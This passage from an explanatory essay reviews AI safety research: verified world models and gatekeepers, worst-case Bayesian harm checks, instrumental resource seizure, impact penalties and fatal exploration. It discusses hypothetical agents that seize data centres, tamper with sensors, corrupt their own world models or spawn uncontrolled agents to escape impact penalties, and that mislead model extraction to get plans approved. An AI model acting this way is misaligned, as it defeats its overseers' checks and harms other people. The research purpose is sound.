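These results show which details people tend to include, but not how they find them, a question Ho and colleagues explicitly leave open. Nobody could plan a route 128 times before taking a step, once for each subset of obstacles, and 20 obstacles would have over a million subsets.

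### Valuing detail the agent does not have

*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) points out a paradox in theories of this kind. An agent must simulate the full scene to calculate exactly how much a simplification loses, so it would be easier to plan with every object from the start.

They propose that people add details while they plan. Their model starts with almost no obstacles and simulates a route to the goal. At each step it checks the real scene just ahead, and if the route runs into an obstacle, it adds that obstacle and plans again from there. It may later drop obstacles it no longer needs. The method resembles Brooks's advice to consult the world instead of storing a complete copy of it.

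Chen and colleagues reanalysed all nine of Ho and colleagues' experiments. In two experiments with hidden obstacles, their model's predictions correlated with what people revealed at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the earlier theory. In a memory test, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.95 for their model and 0.93 for the earlier theory.

A physics task distinguished the two theories more clearly. People predicted which bucket a ball would land in after falling through a set of obstacles, and then had to recall the obstacles' positions. Some obstacles would deflect the ball without changing which bucket it landed in. The earlier theory predicts that people will ignore these, but people remembered them well. Across the objects tested, the correlation with people's memory was 0.84 for Chen and colleagues' model and −0.65 for the earlier theory. People seem to represent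 the obstacles that the ball hits in their mental simulation, whether or not they affect the answer.

Adding details only when needed was also efficient in 40 randomly generated mazes, giving the best overall result for most combinations of memory and computation penalties. Including every obstacle was better when the penalty was high for computation and low for memory, because the just-in-time method may have to plan several times. The just-in-time method can also produce a longer route, since it never examines obstacles on paths it doesn't simulate. The tasks suited this method because everything was visible, nothing moved before the person acted, and only nearby objects mattered.

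The decision is harder when the agent can't simply look up a detail, because it has to estimate the value of a better model using the coarse model it already has. The faults that make the model worth improving can also distort this estimate. In the example with the safe option, suppose the agent's model gives the risky option a 1% chance of yielding 20 points, when the true chance is 50%. If the chance in the model is q, and q is below 0.6, the agent will value a perfect test at 10q points, because the test would let it gain 10 points with probability q. It therefore values the test at 0.1 points when the test is really worth 5, and turns down another test that would use up only 0.92 points. If its model doesn't include the possibility at all, it values the test at zero.

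Experience with similar problems can provide a better estimate, but Chen and colleagues note that such estimates don't easily carry over to new tasks. An agent can also treat failed predictions as a sign that its model needs more detail, but it will only see failures in situations it reaches.

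## How good must a model be to show that a plan is safe?

An agent that improves its model after failed predictions has to fail first. That is acceptable if the delivery robot arrives late, but not if it knocks someone down the stairs. To prevent such accidents, someone has to use the model to reject dangerous plans in advance, which requires a different kind of accuracy. When the aim is a good average reward, errors in both directions matter, because the planner may choose a bad plan or overlook a good one. A safety check lets a dangerous plan through only if the model understates the danger, so the requirement is one-sided:

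P̂(harm | plan) ≥ P(harm | plan)

Suppose the robot needs 1.5 seconds to cross a hallway, and a person is 4 metres from its path. A "speed-limit" model assumes only that nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second. It barely predicts where the person will go, but under that assumption they can cover at most 3 metres before the robot is across, so the robot can cross safely. A "straight-line" model predicts that people keep walking in the same direction, which is right 99% of the time. This makes it better for estimating delivery times, but a robot that relied on it to decide when to cross would eventually cross in front of someone who turned.

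The speed-limit model *overapproximates* the hallway, meaning that it allows every movement that can really happen, along with many that won't. This imprecision makes the robot less useful. In a busy hallway somebody is always within 3 metres, so the robot would never cross. A model that predicted certain harm from every plan would also meet the requirement, but it would rule out every plan. Once a model never understates harm, making it more precise doesn't make the robot safer, but it lets the robot carry out more of the safe plans.

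### A model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems around checks of this kind. In this design, a world model describes how the system's outputs would affect the world, a *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The AI system itself can be a neural network that nobody understands. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system screens DNA sequences before anyone synthesises them. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the system has to verify that a sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit.

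Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot provide such assurance. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them. The paper compares the present state of AI with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and engineers with a deeper theory later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade.

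To show that a plan is safe, the model has to cover every future effect that matters to the safety specification. Where feasible, it should overapproximate, which means including every outcome that could happen, even if it also includes some that could not. Dalrymple and colleagues grade models by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data |
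| 1 | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models that scientists have proposed |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

MuZero's model would be at Level 1. Level 5 is possible only for some guarantees, such as a proof that a program always returns a correctly sorted list. One system can mix levels, with strict models of its own machinery and looser ones of people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and understandable, so they suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and checking the plan against all of them. The speed-limit model does this, and infra-Bayesian agents use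 sets of probabilities in a similar way.

The paper also grades verifiers from 0, for no guarantee, to 10, for a proof short enough for people to read. Strong guarantees start at Level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not covered. Unlike a reward, a specification must be something the agent can satisfy completely, which removes the pressure to keep optimising.

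### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to this approach through a programme that Dalrymple launched. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), the programme's revised thesis, describes the original plan as showing that AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so building a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper". By April 2025, nine UK teams were working on methods for providing such guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

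ARIA has since changed the plan considerably. It dropped the strand that would have trained specialised AI models because general-purpose models now seemed likely to gain many of the same abilities, as Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). ARIA moved the strand's £18 million to software tools. It also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, now thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely.

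So far the programme has mainly produced theory and tools. Its main product, an open-source toolkit, is still under development. People and AI agents will use it to write world models and specifications, and a trusted program will check the proofs. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams are designing languages for models that "soundly over approximate" real systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a team that interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. ARIA is also putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme page does not report any AI system that already runs a physical process under such a guarantee.

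Software is a sensible place to start because people wrote its rules, so a model of it can be nearly exact. There is also a precedent in HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which components with proofs of correctness withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But success in cybersecurity would be little evidence that anyone can build adequate models of people or economies, where the original proposal faces its hardest problems. In an interview reported in Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, Dalrymple himself said that the science needed to rely on advanced AI systems was unlikely to arrive in time, and that the next best thing was to control and limit the damage.

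### Judging a plan by its most alarming theory

Outside software, several theories of the world may fit the available data but imply different levels of danger for the same plan. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. If the committee averages its members' estimates of harm, the other members can pull the result below the correct estimate, which can't happen if it uses the highest estimate.

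Suppose the robot has three theories about a plan, and the highest acceptable probability of harm is 0.01.

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.00060 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.002 | 0.00078 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00050 |

The average probability of harm is the sum of the last column, 0.00188, so a check based on the average permits the plan. A check based on the worst case uses theory C's probability of harm, 0.05, and forbids the plan. If C is true, the probability of harm is about 27 times the average.

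A strict Bayesian would object to relying on the worst theory, C, because it is probably false. If the weights are right, plans like this one will cause harm about 0.19% of the time, well within the limit. One reason to use the worst theory anyway is that the weights may be wrong, since they depend on a prior that nobody can fully justify. Another is that a planner searching for plans that pass a check based on the average will tend to find those whose danger the average understates, which is the same selection effect as in the optimizer's curse.

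Bengio and colleagues take the worst case over only a plausible set of theories. Including every conceivable theory would be useless, because any plan leads to disaster in some theory. They rank the theories by weight, highest first, and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. That share is 0.60/0.60 = 1 for A, 0.39/0.99 ≈ 0.39 for B, and 0.01/1 = 0.01 for C. The check therefore keeps C and forbids the plan if α is 0.01 or less. If α is 0.05, for example, it excludes C and permits the plan.

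How small α must be depends on w, the weight the true theory had before any observations. Unlucky observations can reduce that weight, but the chance that it ever falls below δw is at most δ. The combined weight of the theories can't exceed 1, so the true theory's share of it is at least as large as its weight. If α is less than δw, the true theory therefore remains in the set as long as its weight doesn't fall below δw. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate in the set never understates the true probability of harm. For example, if w = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.005, and the check would forbid the plan.

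This result holds even when the agent's own actions affect what it observes. However, nobody knows w, because nobody knows which theory is true, so we can't be certain that α is small enough. The guarantee also depends on realizability, meaning that the true theory is among those considered. If it isn't, w is zero and no α is small enough.

Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler rule, which multiplies each theory's weight by its estimated probability of harm and uses the estimate from the theory with the highest product. In the example, that theory is B, and its estimate of 0.002 is low enough to permit the plan. The rule's guarantee holds only if the observations are independent and come from an unchanging source, and only after some unspecified number of them. Until then, the rule could permit the plan even if C is true.

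### The effect of adding theories

If nobody had thought of theory C, every version of the check would have permitted the plan. Adding theories can raise the highest estimate of harm but never lower it, so it helps protect against such omissions but can also make the check more restrictive.

Suppose a plan is harmless, and each theory in the set has an independent 2% chance of wrongly putting the plan's danger above the limit. The chance that none of them does this is 0.98 raised to the number of theories.

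| Additional theories | Chance of forbidding the harmless plan |
|---|---|
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 500 | 99.996% |

With enough theories, the check will reject nearly every plan. It may even reject doing nothing, if some theory predicts that the robot will cause harm by standing still. Ammann mentions that the check could avoid this by limiting only how much a plan raises the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

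Bengio and colleagues tested their rules in a simulated game of up to 25 turns. On each turn an agent chose one of ten options, whose average rewards depended on a hidden pattern of ten yes-or-no features. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns was a separate theory, and all were equally likely at the start. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game, so the most profitable options were also the most dangerous.

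When α was close to zero, the check rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the check rarely intervened and the agent often died. In between, the results resembled those of a check based on the average, though sometimes the agent earned less and died more often than with that check. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the cautious rule offers a better compromise, but its setup favoured the average, because the starting weights matched the way the game really chose its pattern. The guarantee also requires a very small α, below about 0.00005 for a prior weight of 1/1,024 on the truth and δ = 0.05.

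The cautious rule is also useful when an agent could tamper with the evidence. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another might predict when the sensors record harm. Both make the same predictions while the sensors work, so no amount of data from that period can tell them apart. A small enough α is likely to keep both theories in the set. If the theory about real harm also counts tampering as harmful, the check could stop the agent's first attempt to disable a sensor.

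### Objections and replies

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world may be too complex to model well enough. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty, and the guarantee will then be weaker where the model is less reliable. The second is that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This argument is less persuasive for accidents, which need no plan. Even for deliberate harm, a verifier has to cover every route to success, while an attacker has to predict only one. Their third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a model makes them explicit. That is true, but an explicit assumption may still be too vague to permit any useful action. For a chatbot that gives personal advice, a verifier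 whose model allowed for everything people might do with the advice could approve almost none of it.

A proof that a plan is safe applies only to the model. Attackers have broken into formally verified computer systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover. Small errors in the model also add up. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is certainly safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. With ε = 0.0001, this is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000.

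Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time and monitoring it for observations that contradict the model. If any appear, a simpler backup takes over, because switching off the controller of a moving car, for example, would be dangerous. Monitoring works well when small mismatches between the model and reality appear before large ones, but it can't prevent an accident that is the first sign of an error.

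The specification is harder to check automatically, because no proof can show that it expresses what people want. A rule that the robot must never touch anyone would permit it to park in front of a fire exit. An agent that searches hard for acceptable plans is likely to find such gaps. A program of a few hundred lines can check the proofs, but people have to understand the specification and the assumptions behind the model. Ammann expects this to become the main human task as AI systems produce more of the proofs, and ARIA is funding tools that show reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions. AI systems could also draft specifications, but a proof checker would not detect anything missing from the draft.

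### Taking the model from a capable agent

If an agent already acts well in a complex environment, designers might be able to use the extraction method of Richens and colleagues to recover a model of that environment from the agent's choices, rather than build one themselves for the verifier. But the model's estimates could be too high or too low, so the verifier would have to add a margin for error to each one. For a 1% risk and goals of depth 50, the margin would be about 0.02, which by itself exceeds the limit of 0.01 in the three-theory example. An agent trained to get its plans approved might also learn to make misleading choices on the test goals used to extract the model.

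Dalrymple and colleagues mention a different kind of extraction, in which researchers turn the agent's policy into a form people can understand and prove that the policy is safe, without a separate world model. This could help where a good model is too hard to build, but a policy can be much more complicated than the world it deals with. The rules of chess, for example, are far simpler than a strategy for playing it well.

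## Why might an agent seize resources to become more certain?

Giving an agent only small goals with a definite end, such as returning to a dock, may not stop it from seizing resources. Designers might try this because a safety check does not protect anything its specification leaves out, hoping that the agent will stop once it succeeds. But the agent judges its success from its observations and its world model, either of which could be wrong. It may have a reason to keep acquiring sensors and computers if they would reduce its doubt and nothing in its goal protects other people's property.

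### A proof and ten paperclips

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) credits the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky with speculating that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the machine converts the whole solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing, killing humanity in the process.

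Yudkowsky thought this could happen if an AI failed to look far enough ahead, but he expected an AI capable of rebuilding the solar system to notice the harm. He was more critical of designers who might make the proof the AI's only goal. People want a proof so that someone can read it, and they wouldn't kill everyone to get it, but a goal that includes only the proof leaves out both of these points.

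The extra computers in that scenario help with a very hard problem, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* (2014) that an easy task could have the same result, which he called *infrastructure profusion*. John Danaher's commentary for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, quotes Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make a million paperclips. After apparently making them, the AI still cannot assign exactly zero probability to having failed, so it makes more. It might also build a huge computer to look for obscure ways it could have failed. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 12* apply the same reasoning to a target of ten paperclips.

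### How small a gain is enough

Suppose success is worth 1 and failure is worth 0. If the chance of failure is f, the expected value is 1 − f, so further checking raises the expected value by as much as it lowers f.

| Chance of failure now | Chance after more checking | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.009 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 0.000000999 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a trillion | 0.000000000999 |

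The gains from further checking shrink quickly but never reach zero. An agent that compares plans only by expected value will therefore prefer the more certain plan, even if the checking takes a city's entire electricity supply, because its calculation leaves out the harm to the city. Yudkowsky likewise wrote that converting the solar system might add very little to an AI's chance of success and still be desirable to it, if its goal gave no weight to what was there before.

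Almost any penalty for continuing would stop the agent much earlier. Once the chance of failure is one in a million, perfect certainty can add only a millionth of the goal's value. For the delivery robot, whose dock is worth 10 points, that gain is 0.00001 points, and the robot loses a whole point on a single trip down the short corridor. But the penalty has to fall on the agent itself, so a price on electricity will not deter an agent that can take electricity without paying.

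Seizing resources is also risky for an agent that has more to do. Suppose an agent repeats a task every day, and stealing a data centre would reduce its daily chance of failure from one in a million to one in a billion. If people respond by permanently shutting the agent down, it loses the value of all its future days. The theft is worthwhile only if the chance of shutdown is below about one in a million. The risk of shutdown gives no protection against an agent that nobody can stop, and little against one that has already finished its only task.

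### What the argument assumes

The argument needs an agent that is never completely certain, resources that make it more certain, and an objective that includes nothing else.

A Bayesian agent keeps some doubt about any fact it learns through its senses. Designers could make the agent assign zero probability to failure after a successful count, but it could not then notice a real mistake. Rounding can also remove the doubt by accident, because the usual computer number format keeps about 16 significant digits and so stores 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ as exactly 1. This is not a reliable safeguard, since an agent could do a lot of damage before its doubt became that small.

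Doubt also matters only if the agent can act on it. An agent that discovers a missing paperclip can make another, so checking has some value. If the paperclips were due at noon and noon has passed, a recount cannot change the outcome, so the formula for the value of information gives it a value of zero.

More resources do not always reduce doubt. If three cameras each make a mistake 1% of the time, independently, they are all wrong one time in a million. But if there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a shared software fault makes them all wrong, adding more cameras will not bring the chance of error below that. The agent would need a different kind of evidence. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) uses a Bayesian model of a reasoning agent to argue that there are important limits on how much self-modification can improve its predictions. That weakens the idea of a machine that becomes all-knowing by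 rewriting itself, but the paperclip argument requires only a tiny improvement, and the agent could also add sensors.

The easiest assumption to change is that the objective contains nothing else. Most proposed remedies add something to the objective, but they differ in what they add.

### A formal model of resource acquisition

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned the general claim about resources into a theorem. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources determine which actions are available. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states, and it always picks the best feasible strategy. It is *indifferent* to a region if it values all of that region's possible states equally.

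A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region that replaces the resources it uses and produces new ones, as solar panels do when they return more energy than it took to build them. Let u be the value of the best result the agent can achieve in the other regions without taking anything from this one. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in this region. If a cheap lunch here would supply the resources for a strategy elsewhere that is worth more than u, then every optimal strategy takes resources from this region. If the agent does care about the region, the same result holds as long as the strategy elsewhere is worth more than u + Δ, where Δ is the difference in value between the region's best and worst states.

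The paper's "Bit Universe" example illustrates the theorem. Each region is a row of cells containing 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or 1 for a unit of energy, which leaves an X, and can spend a unit to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible, but some regions count more than others. Suppose region A starts as 0000 and counts fully, and people live in region H, which starts as 1010.

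| Agent's options | Final A | Final H | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot touch H, and each 1 in H counts 0 | XX11 | 1010 | 2 |
| Can use H, and each 1 in H counts 0 | 1111 | XXXX | 4 |
| Can use H, and each 1 in H counts 0.6 | 111X | 1X1X | 4.2 |

An agent that is indifferent to H burns all of it. If the agent cares about H, it keeps the 1s but still burns the 0s, which the people living there may have wanted to keep. Caring about a region is therefore not enough to protect it if the agent cares about the wrong features.

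Benson-Tilsen and Soares disagree with critics who expect powerful machines to leave people alone because resources are plentiful elsewhere. They argue that a maximizer would take both those resources and the Earth's, unless the effort of taking the Earth's outweighed the benefit. The Earth's resources include sunlight, which delivers roughly 10 million joules a day to each square metre of land. They accept that an agent would trade with people, but only while trade gained it more than force would.

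The model's agent is outside its universe, knows exactly what every action will do, and can find the best strategy, however complicated. The theorem supports the worry about open-ended goals but does not cover the paperclip case. An agent that knew everything would know that it had made ten paperclips, and if ten gave it the highest possible score, no strategy could be worth more than u. Taking extra resources might then be as good as leaving them, but not better. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the result may have little bearing on which strategies a limited algorithm would find, and they leave to later work whether limited agents would seek computing power or information to resolve their uncertainty.

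### A small chance of a vast payoff

An open-ended goal can justify research even when success is very unlikely. Suppose an agent can use its present resources to produce 1 unit of value. It estimates a one-in-a-billion chance that a better theory of physics would let it reach a trillion times as many resources. If value rises in proportion to resources, the research is worth 10⁻⁹ × 10¹² = 1,000 units on average, so the agent should put everything it has into physics. If the research fails, there may be an even less likely theory with a larger payoff.

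An agent that compares thousands of speculative theories is especially vulnerable to the optimizer's curse, and it has no past cases it can use to check a probability of one in a billion.

A limit on total value also removes the incentive, but only while the agent has other uses for its resources. If no outcome can be worth more than 100 units, the research is worth at most 0.0000001 units, so the agent does better to use its resources now. Once it has done all it can with them, even that tiny gain makes the research worth doing, and the agent has the same incentive as the paperclip maker. The agent could instead ignore extremely unlikely outcomes, but others might then exploit it with a series of trades that each look acceptable and together leave it worse off. *Superintelligence 12* also mentions risk aversion and short time horizons, which make ambitious investments less attractive.

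### Telling the agent when to stop

The simplest remedy is a bounded goal, such as making between 800,000 and 1.5 million paperclips. Bostrom replied that the agent can still doubt whether the number is in that range. A deadline helps more, because checking is useless after it passes. But an agent could seize resources before the deadline, or keep working after it in case its clock is fast. Yudkowsky pointed out that if no later event can undo the agent's success, the agent has no reason to preserve itself afterward. This assumes the agent knows it has succeeded, however, and the problem arises because the agent has doubts.

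Another remedy is to build an agent that *satisfices*, an idea the economist Herbert Simon proposed in 1956. Such an agent accepts any plan above some threshold instead of looking for the best one. If it needed only a 95% chance of having made its paperclips, it could count them once and stop. However, seizing a data centre to check them would also pass the threshold, and as Bostrom objects, nothing guarantees that the agent will reach 95% in a way people would consider sensible. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that the agent could reliably meet its threshold by building a powerful maximizer to do the job.

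The agent's choice depends largely on how it searches for plans. If it considers simple plans first and takes the first one that passes, it will probably count the paperclips. If it picks at random from all the plans that pass, the chance that it picks a dangerous one depends on what fraction of them are dangerous.

Commenters on *Superintelligence 12* suggested limits on energy, processor cycles and the area in which the agent may act. Such limits are easier to state than a full list of human values, and unlike a satisficing threshold, they rule out large plans directly. But they have to cover everything the agent causes, or the agent could stay within them by getting people or other machines to do the work. Even tight limits can permit serious harm, since starting a fire takes very little energy. Yudkowsky proposed using physical quantities less rigidly, with the AI spending more effort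 on checking a plan's consequences the more mass the plan would affect.

### Penalties for changing the world

Researchers have also tried to penalize the impact of a plan, whatever resources it uses. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the agent the objective

U = u − μR

where u is a bounded score for the task, R measures how much the agent changes the world, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. They compare the world in which the agent runs with one in which it never switched on. To make the second world possible, the start signal passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. In one version, the designers describe the world by billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. R is then the largest difference that switching the agent on makes to the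 probability of any combination of their values.

The paperclip maker shows how the penalty works, here with invented values for impact.

| Plan | Task score u | Impact R |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Make the paperclips and count them | 0.999999 | 0.01 |
| Also seize data centres to check | 0.999999999 | 0.9 |

The agent makes the paperclips and stops for any μ between about 0.000001 and 100. The range is wide because extra certainty is worth so little that even a slight penalty outweighs it. If the goal were open-ended and seizing the data centres scored a million, no value of μ would make the agent choose to make the paperclips and stop. It would seize the data centres for any μ below about 1.1 million and do nothing for any μ above that.

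Armstrong and Levinstein warn about this kind of jump. Designers might start with a very large μ, lower it until the agent does something useful, and find that its first action is dangerous. They also think that some useful tasks may have no safe setting, because news that an AI had acted could affect politics and the development of AI. One of their proposals for allowing a desired effect uses two AIs to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each AI supplies one coordinate and considers only the case in which the other is switched off. In that case the laser would miss, so each AI expects its answer to have little impact. Together, the two answers aim the laser correctly and deflect the asteroid. This fails if either AI can see that the other is running.

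*Attainable utility preservation*, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), penalizes changes in the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, give the measure as

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ |Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the best value the agent could achieve for goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose three other goals would be worth 10, 5 and 5 after doing nothing. If seizing a data centre raised them to 16, 9 and 9, its impact would be 14/20 = 0.7. A recount that lowered the first to 9.9 would have an impact of only 0.005. Gains count as well as losses, so the measure directly discourages the agent from acquiring power.

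Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that this penalty worked in simple test environments even when the other goals were chosen at random. The agents earned their main reward and avoided side effects that nobody had specified. Naiff and Goel describe a loophole. The measure covers only the agent's own abilities, so the agent could gain influence without a matching penalty by building a second agent outside its control or persuading a person to act for it.

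Choosing the weight of the penalty is again difficult. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a method that adjusts the weight while the system runs and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This guarantee is useful for mistakes that people can observe and survive, but it does not rule out a disastrous first failure.

### Judging impact also takes a model

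An agent has to predict its impact before it acts, so the penalty depends on its world model. Naiff and Goel point out that the agent uses this model to predict both what its plan will do and what would happen otherwise. The second prediction can be misleading even if it is accurate. For example, if "otherwise" means that a self-driving car stops steering as it enters a bend, the car compares its plan with a crash.

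If an agent's model leaves something out, the agent will give a harmful plan too low a penalty. The robot whose model contained no vase would calculate no impact from breaking it. In Armstrong and Levinstein's measure, an agent that cannot predict a quantity will also tend to give it similar probabilities with and without its own action. They regard this as useful because the agent isn't penalized for accidental effects, such as when its choice of breakfast happens to swing a close election. But a dangerous plan can also get a low penalty because the agent cannot predict its effects.

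As in a safety check, overestimates are safer than underestimates, but the model must still represent what people care about. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's argument about an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth, which the AI calculates will significantly change the planets' orbits within a billion years. If the effects are measured by displaced mass, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison.

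The agent may also have a reason to corrupt its own model. Naiff and Goel argue that an agent could escape the penalty by changing its model until its plans appeared to have little impact. They consider this more tempting than tampering with a reward signal, because it leaves the agent free to pursue its goals in the real world. One reply is that an agent committed to low impact would want its future versions to share that commitment, so it would protect the model. Armstrong and Levinstein are not fully reassured by this. For example, if the designers defined the probabilities as the output of a certain box, the agent could alter the box.

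### Would trained systems behave like this?

Sceptics doubt that agents will usually pursue power in dangerous ways just because power is useful. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of the claim that most agents will seek power. It also argues that neither the leading informal defence nor the mathematical theorems establish this version. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks the claim has some truth but may predict little, because we cannot always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. He finds it more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This fits the data-centre example, where the theft was worthwhile only for an agent that almost nobody could stop.

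Training may also produce an agent that is very different from a maximizer with one goal. If training episodes end when a task is complete, endless rechecking earns no reward, and the learned policy may stop where its training examples stopped. This is less reassuring for a system that searches widely for new plans, because it can find strategies that never appeared in training. The danger therefore depends heavily on how much a system plans and on whether it ranks its plans by a single score that leaves out side effects.

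The existing evidence does not settle whether an agent would seize resources to become more certain. The paperclip story is a thought experiment, Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result concerns an ideal agent, and Turner's agents operated in very small environments. Oh and Gobet describe language models that lost reward for every token and learned to write less on easier problems. This shows that penalizing computation can limit how much a trained system uses, at least when the system cannot avoid the penalty.

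Incidents are also hard to interpret. A programming agent that runs its tests twice is only being careful, and one that exceeds its permissions may be confused or may need the access to finish its task. A more informative experiment would offer an agent further checks on a task it had clearly completed. The checks would use other people's resources, and the experiment would vary how much certainty they added. If the agent kept checking when the gain was negligible, the paperclip argument would describe it well. If it stopped, that would be reassuring about that agent but weak evidence about a more capable one with less reason to expect to be stopped.

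## When are experiments made to improve a model dangerous?

An agent can recount its paperclips without disturbing anything else, but it can learn some facts only by changing the world and observing the result. Suppose the delivery robot passes a door that nobody ever uses. It considers the door equally likely to lead to a shortcut or to a stairwell the robot would fall down. While the door stays shut, the robot would see the same things in either case, so the odds stay even however long it watches.

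A learner that only predicts its observations does not have this problem because, as the software guide *AIXIjs* (2017) notes, enough data can overcome any bias in its prior. But an agent that acts can keep avoiding the data it needs. Unless the robot finds a floor plan or sees someone else open the door, it has to try the door or remain ignorant.

An agent may also not know which acts are irreversible. Suppose a robot has never used two identical doors, one leading to the shortcut and the other to the stairwell. If it tries one, it will fall half the time, but if it tries neither, it will never find the shortcut. No method of learning avoids both losses, because the robot would have to know which door is safe before trying either.

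Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most learning algorithms with proven limits on regret treat every mistake as recoverable and essentially rely on trying all possible behaviours. The extraction theorems similarly assume that the agent can reach any state from any other.

### Why a guarantee of success can be fatal

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied what happens without that assumption. They consider an agent that is *strongly asymptotically optimal*, which means that in every computable environment, with probability 1,

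V\* − V^π → 0 as time goes on.

Here V^π is the value of the agent's policy from its present position, on a scale from 0 to 1, and V\* is the best value that any policy could achieve from there. This standard is modest because it ignores past mistakes. A robot lying broken at the bottom of the stairwell meets it if no policy could do better from there. Agents that meet the standard exist in theory. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, had already described one that explores more when it expects to learn more.

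The theorem has two assumptions about the true environment. The first, called *No Heaven*, is that the agent can never approach a position in which it would receive nearly maximal rewards forever. The second is that destruction stays accessible, meaning that some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed, computable plan of limited length would destroy the agent with probability at least ε. Under these assumptions, the agent is destroyed with probability 1. If destruction stops being accessible, the agent may survive, but Cohen and colleagues call it *incapacitated*, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its freedom before it could no longer destroy itself.

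The main step of the proof shows that the agent must try everything, over and over. Suppose the robot opens a certain door 50 times and then never again, and consider a second world that behaves exactly like the real one until the 51st opening, after which every reward is maximal forever. Nothing the robot has observed distinguishes the two worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second world, opening the door once more would be worth 1, while the robot's behaviour is worth less by a margin that never disappears. The robot is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the second world, which the guarantee has to cover because that world is computable. The same argument applies after any number of openings, so an agent with the guarantee must keep opening the door forever.

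The rest is multiplication. If each trial destroys the agent with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n trials is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero. For a door that destroys the robot with probability 0.001 per trial, the figures are:

| Trials | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
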